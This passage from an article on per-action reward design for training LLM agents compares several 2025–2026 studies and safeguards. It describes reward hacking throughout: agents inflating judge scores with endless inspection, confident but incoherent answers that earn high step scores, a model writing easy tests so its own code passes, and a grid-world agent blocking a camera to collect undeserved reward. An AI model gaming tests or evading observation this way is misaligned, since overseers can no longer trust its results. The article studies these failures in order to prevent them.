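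A model can also learn to predict results without checking steps. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rapidly got better at predicting the result, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Checking that a coach model's scores predict success is therefore not enough to validate it, because it could still give low scores to the wrong actions.

A model that locates the first error only 49.1% of the time can still label most steps correctly. To locate an error at the tenth step, it has to label all ten steps correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would do this about 49% of the time by getting 93% of labels right, or 87% for an error at the fifth step. As in the toy case, random mistakes at that rate would do little harm in training. A consistent mistake, such as never flagging omissions, could do much more harm, and a single accuracy figure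 doesn't show whether the model makes one.

Accuracy also drops within mathematics as the problems get harder. In the same comparison, a 7-billion-parameter scoring model trained on labels from sampled continuations scored 62.5 on primary-school problems and 7.7 on OmniMath. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model prompted as a judge much as MAPPA's coach is, fell from 89.8 to 69.1. A coach that is reliable on a team's early, easy tasks may therefore be less reliable on later, harder ones.

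Skill at solving problems does not reliably predict skill at judging them. Fan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems and another with TIPS. The copy trained to solve problems improved from 53.3% to 55.8% on the 2026 AIME, but its score for locating errors fell from 63.8 to 62.8. The copy trained with TIPS stayed at 53.3% on the AIME, while its score for locating errors rose to 77.7. Li and colleagues expect stronger general models to make more reliable coaches. That may be true on average, but a developer would still need to test each coach on the kind of work it will score.

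Locating errors more accurately may also matter less than the benchmark suggests. In another test, the scoring models had to pick the best of eight solutions to each mathematics problem. TIPS training had improved the thinking model's error location by 25 points, but it raised the share of correct picks by only half a point, from 72.8% to 73.3%. Training agents on TIPS scores would test directly whether the extra accuracy helps, but Fan and colleagues did not do this.

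## When do per-action rewards make training worse?

Per-action rewards make training worse when an agent can earn good scores without getting closer to a finished result and training continues to follow those scores. Zhao and colleagues found this with their video-editing agent in October 2026. When a judge's scores carried the same weight throughout training, the agent kept inspecting footage, and 44.1% of its runs hit a limit before they were complete. When the same scores counted only in the first part of training, the agent did better than one trained on outcomes alone.

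### The video-editing experiment

The tasks come from 49 films and their released trailers. In Content Selection, the agent picks the shots that belong in a stretch of the trailer. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order. In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut, it adds dialogue, music and transitions to a fixed sequence of shots and renders the result.

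All the agents started from the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks. The test set had 81 tasks from six other films, and each agent attempted every task four times. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the individual turns. A program scored the results of the first two task types, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored Fine Cut, and both scored Rough Cut.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
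|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome plus judge, constant weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Outcome plus judge, decaying weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The overall score averages all 81 tasks, and the approximate figure is the value that gives the right average.)

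With a constant weight, the agent did worse than the outcome-only agent on every task type except Fine Cut. On Content Selection it did worse than the untrained model, and barely better than the 0.478 it could have scored by selecting every shot. With a decaying weight, the agent scored 0.034 higher overall than the outcome-only agent, and almost 90% of that gain came from Fine Cut. A smaller gain on Narrative Sequencing slightly outweighed small losses on the other two types.

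Fine Cut has the longest runs, averaging more than 60 turns under outcome-only training, compared with 30 to 40 on the other task types. Its runs also mix good and bad turns more. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as positive and 36% as negative. On the other task types, it rated 43% to 55% as positive and only 9% to 12% as negative. A single score for the whole run therefore gives the wrong sign to more turns on Fine Cut, so theory predicts per-action credit should help there. But Gemini 3.8 Flash also supplied the process rewards, so its ratings aren't independent evidence.

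Fine Cut is also the only task type whose outcome score comes entirely from an LLM. The two judges are different models from the same family. If they have similar biases, training on one judge's scores could raise the other's without improving the edits. Ratings from human editors would help show whether the edits improved. Each row of the table also comes from a single training run.

### How good turns crowded out finished work

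With a constant weight, the judge's scores rose throughout training, but the outcome scores fell after update 30.

| Average per run | Outcome only | Constant weight | Decaying weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 45 | 82 | 57 |
| Tool calls | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Images viewed | 84 | 144 | 130 |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
| Runs that hit a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

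The process rewards encouraged looking at the footage, reasoning at length and correcting mistakes. These habits are useful up to a point, and even outcome-only training raised the number of images viewed from 32 to 84. But the agent trained with a constant weight on the process rewards kept increasing these behaviours until it had no turns left to deliver a result.

The formula compares what different attempts do at the same turn number, which can penalise finishing even though there is no bonus for length. In an invented example, four attempts reach turn 40. One submits its edit and gets 0.6 from the judge, while the others inspect another clip and get 0.8 each. After normalisation, the submission has a process advantage of −1.5 and each inspection has +0.5. With a weight of 0.5, these become −0.75 and +0.25. If the four attempts have similar outcomes, training makes the submission less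 likely.

This effect could reinforce itself. Once every attempt at a task runs out of turns and scores zero, the outcome advantage is also zero, and the judge's scores are the only training signal left. The results are consistent with an agent that fails to finish rather than one that edits badly. If every run that hit a limit scored zero, the completed runs would have averaged about 0.60, well above the other agents' scores, although the completed runs may have been on easier tasks.

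Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely solved the problem. The agent still inspected far more footage than the outcome-only agent, but it usually finished. Zhao and colleagues chose this window after seeing the constant-weight run go wrong. A developer with a new kind of task would have to find the right moment again, probably by watching for when process scores keep rising but outcomes stop improving.

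They also tested feedback on every token. A frozen copy of the original model was given extra information, and the agent learned to match the copy's token probabilities. When the copy was given the reference answers, the agent scored 0.277 overall, about the same as with no training. When the copy was given written suggestions for each turn, the agent scored 0.044. Its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and in 35% of runs it didn't look at any images. The suggestions produced gradients about 14 times as large as the reference answers did, which may have caused the collapse, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

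A similar divergence appeared on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent only on learned step scores. The scores climbed steadily, but the agent's success rate rose and then fell. The experiment used GRPO with the sum of the step scores as a single reward for each whole run. Training therefore never divided credit between the steps, so the problem lay in what the scores measured.

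### Why scores and outcomes come apart

A scoring model can approve every step of a wrong solution. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a model has to maximise this fraction for positive numbers:

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

The model assumed all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, about 0.81. Its solution still got a process score of 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for wrong answers to that problem, because it was orderly and its inequalities were plausible.

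Training only on a scoring model's step scores produces more of whatever that model rates highly. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the product of its step scores as the only reward. Its accuracy averaged 10.0% across six tests, compared with 24.8% for outcome-only GRPO. The scoring model used in training gave answers from this kind of model an average of 0.51, while a second scoring model gave them 0.03. The answers had numbered steps and a confident structure, but their reasoning was incoherent.

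Summing per-action scores causes problems even if each score is fair, because three mediocre turns can total more than one good one. *Stop Summation* (2025), by Jie Cheng and colleagues, identifies summing as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. In the paper's mathematics experiments, training on summed scores collapsed almost immediately.

Process scores can also work against the outcome. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, a July paper on agents that act in the real world, split the variance of a combined reward $R = O + \beta\Phi$ into three parts:

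$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

Here $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ is the process score and $\beta$ is its weight, all compared across attempts at one task. If attempts with better process scores tend to fail, the covariance is negative and the process score cancels part of the outcome's signal. If every attempt succeeds, the first and last terms are zero, so the process score alone determines the update, and the agent is trained only on how it carries out a task it has already mastered. Li and Shi report that rewards for generic good practice, such as reading a file before changing it, tend to limit performance at this stage.

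Some scores barely distinguish good actions from bad ones. Li and Shi considered rewarding a software-repair agent for the share of hidden tests it passed, but none of its attempts made partial progress, so they all got the same reward and it provided no signal. Scores that differ only by noise are worse, because normalisation can turn the noise into full-sized advantages. Li and Shi also cite a 2026 finding by Modecrua and colleagues that naive per-turn rewards can lower performance when the scores discriminate poorly and the advantages point in the wrong direction. MAPPA's coach gave higher scores to regression tasks, which could have that effect by making sound work on classification look below average.

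Developers knew about several of these problems before the recent work on agents. In January 2025, DeepSeek gave three reasons in *DeepSeek-R1* for not using a process reward model to train its reasoning model. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning, although an agent's turns largely remove that difficulty. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and the weak results of scoring models on agent runs suggest that this is at least as true for agents. Third, DeepSeek argued that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model takes more resources and complicates training. It still found such models useful for ranking finished answers. Later experiments support its warning about hacking, but they also show that the damage depends heavily on how training uses the scores.

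### Letting the outcome decide when scores count

One safeguard is to pay process rewards only when the final result is right. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used it to train a model that searches for evidence and then judges which of two long answers is better. Its reward is

$$R = o + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[o>0]\,p$$

where $o$ is the reward for a correct judgement, $p$ is the reward for choosing suitable tools, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[o>0]$ is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 otherwise. With no tool reward, the model became lazy and avoided searching. When it earned the tool reward regardless of its judgement, it searched far too much. With the condition in place, doubling $\lambda$ made no significant difference. The drawback is that a group in which every attempt fails still gives no signal, although that is where step scores could add the most information.

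VeriGate does the reverse and uses process scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. It then normalises the steps' returns-to-go across the group. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it uses ordinary GRPO. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over the same six mathematics tests.

| How training uses the step scores | On every problem | Only when all attempts fail |
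|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one reward per answer | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Summed from each step onward | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Restricting the scores to failed groups matters far more than how training combines them. The restriction adds 16.7 points to the cruder method and about 6 to the finer one. With the restriction, the finer method scores only about one point higher than the cruder one.

The overall benefit is modest. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, but that is an average of percentage changes, and most of it comes from one test, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 points. Dr. GRPO, a variant that uses only outcome rewards, reached 26.6%. At 7 billion parameters, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points.

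The restriction also makes VeriGate rely on the scoring model for the hardest problems, where the scores are least reliable. In the paper's comparison, scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but poorly on a harder set. The team proves that adding the same amount to every summed score in a group has no effect on VeriGate. The proof doesn't cover a trick that adds a little to every step's score. If a stock phrase adds 0.1 to each step, the summed score rises by 1.0 at the first step of a ten-step answer and by 0.1 at the last, so longer answers can still gain an advantage.

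Rezaei Ravari and colleagues always use process scores, but they subtract the average process score of the wrong attempts at a problem from each wrong attempt's score. The bonuses for wrong attempts then average zero, and the flawed solution that scored 0.736 gets a bonus of 0.093. Correct attempts keep their full process scores. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards alone with the same number of attempts per problem. Without the subtraction, the model reached 67.8%, slightly worse than with outcome rewards alone.

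The paper argues that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update. That would be true if it applied to all the attempts, but it applies only to the wrong ones. For an attempt $y$ sampled from the policy,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[y\text{ wrong}]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$$

The right side is the direction that makes wrong answers more probable, and it is generally not zero. A positive bonus shared by all the wrong attempts therefore makes the model more likely to answer wrongly. The subtraction removes this effect, which explains the improvement better than lower noise does.

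RSPO uses step scores only to explore. It trains a temporary copy of the agent on these scores for three updates, lets the copy attempt tasks, and then rescores those attempts by their real outcomes. The main agent trains on its own attempts and a small share of the copy's best ones, with outcome rewards for both. On WebShop, RSPO raised the success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO from 65.1% to 70.6%, averaged over three seeds.

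That comparison isn't equal because the copy needs extra rollouts. A better control trained the copy on outcomes instead of step scores and kept everything else the same. The main agent then reached 64.1%, which suggests that the step scores led to useful new behaviour. But with three seeds and standard deviations above 4 points, the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Penalising clear mistakes

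Programs can often detect a bad action more reliably than a good one. A program can check whether an agent called someone outside business hours, but not whether the call was a sensible way to resolve a dispute. Li and Shi therefore keep the outcome reward, subtract a penalty for actions that break a rule, and add a credit for actions that meet a requirement. They normalise these penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward.

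A penalty with no outcome reward fails because the safest policy is to do nothing. In Li and Shi's tests, this *inaction trap* reduced task success to zero in every training run. They recommend penalising specific actions and never a lack of progress, because penalising a lack of progress would also make doing nothing attractive. The Data Engineer's mistake was an omission, but a program could still penalise the act of handing over the work without X_test.pkl, which is just as easy to check.

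On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcome rewards learned to do the work but broke rules in nearly every run. The full method brought violations close to zero and kept success high, but it needed a few scripted demonstrations of correct behaviour. With neither the demonstrations nor the credits, training did not reliably produce agents that both did the work and followed the rules, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the result.

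Li and Shi then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per run to 0.66, averaged over five seeds. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The agent took about 13 productive actions per run instead of 4, which Li and Shi present as evidence that it hadn't become passive. But the additional, apparently productive actions didn't raise the success rate. That could be a warning sign, given what happened with the video-editing agent, although the TerminalBench tasks may simply have been too hard for the model.

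Rewarding progress can work when a program can verify it. In theorem proving, a proof checker can count the goals that remain after each step. Rewarding each reduction in that count let a 4-billion-parameter model reach 90% success in 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 when only outcomes were rewarded. Li and Shi saw much larger speed-ups in early single runs, but these disappeared when they repeated the training with other seeds. The video-editing results come from one trained agent per scheme, so they also need to be repeated with other seeds.

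Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a narrower form of penalty to train a 397-billion-parameter model for scientific work. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a program that marks definite errors, such as malformed output, invalid tool calls, repeated calls and running into a turn limit. Each marked response gets a weight $w$ between −1 and 1, which changes its advantage only in runs that did better than average:

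$$\tilde A = \begin{cases} wA & \text{if } A > 0\\ A & \text{if } A \le 0\end{cases}$$

In a successful run with an advantage of 1.73, a repeated call with a weight of 0 gets no reinforcement. With a weight of −0.5, its advantage becomes −0.87, so training discourages it although the run succeeded. Under this formula, an agent can't raise its reward through stylistic choices such as long reasoning or careful-looking inspection. In failed runs, however, good and bad actions still get the same penalty. Marking failed calls as errors could also discourage reasonable experiments. The paper doesn't report a comparison with and without these weights, so there is no direct evidence of how much they help.

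### Using the worst step instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* introduces a method called PURE, which replaces the return-to-go with the lowest score from the current step onward:

$$G_t = \min_{\tau \ge t} r_\tau$$

Three turns that score 0.5 each then have a return of 0.5, and a single turn that scores 0.9 has a return of 0.9. Adding mediocre turns can't raise the return. If a solution's scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the first two steps get 0.2 and the last gets 0.8, so many good steps can't offset a serious error.

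In the mathematics experiments, PURE matched training on checked answers with about 30% of the training steps. The best model still needed some outcome rewards, from checked answers to about a tenth of the problems. Sums aren't always harmful, since summing later scores worked better in VeriGate than using each step's score separately. Summing may work there because VeriGate turns the scores off whenever the outcomes can guide training.

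Using the lowest step score as the return suits mathematics, where one wrong step usually spoils the answer, better than it suits agents, which can often recover from mistakes. When a coding agent makes a mistake, the low score for that step lowers the return of every earlier action, even if the agent then reads the error message and repairs the code. One unfairly low score from the judge does the same. Taking another step also can't raise the minimum, so an outcome reward has to give the agent a reason to continue with necessary but risky work.

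### Training each action on approval alone

The methods above leave the final outcome with some influence over earlier actions. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in *MONA* (2025). An overseer rates each action by how useful it expects the action to be in the long run. Training uses that approval and any immediate reward, but passes nothing back from later steps:

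$$G_t = r_t + \text{approval}_t$$

MONA is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up a later one to collect undeserved reward. In one experiment, an LLM wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, because the reward for passing also reinforced the tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depended only on the overseer's opinion of them, so making them easier to pass brought no benefit. In a grid world, an agent given ordinary training learned to block a camera with one box so that it could collect extra reward for moving others, but an agent trained with MONA did not.

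The data-science team has similar opportunities. A Data Engineer that leaks test labels into the features will improve the Analyst's final metrics. If training passes those metrics back to the Engineer, it reinforces the leak even though nobody approved it. Under MONA, the leak is rewarded only if the coach approves of it when it happens. MAPPA probably sums scores separately for each agent, which would give it part of this protection. But each agent's early turns would still get credit for its own later scores, so an agent could set up a high score for itself within its own few turns.

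With MONA, the agent can't learn from delayed results that the overseer failed to predict. If an unusual way of preparing the data leads to much better predictions, an agent in ordinary training can discover this through trial and error. MONA will reinforce it only if the overseer recognises its value in advance. This limits performance most on tasks where the agent could find strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

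MONA also can't stop an agent from exploiting the overseer within a single action, for example with a persuasive but wrong explanation. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the video editing failure either, because the agent gained approval for each inspection separately and didn't need to plan across turns. If the overseer still approves of inspecting footage on turn 80, the agent will learn to do it. To train the agent to finish, the overseer would have to know how many turns remain and rate submitting the edit above inspecting one more clip.
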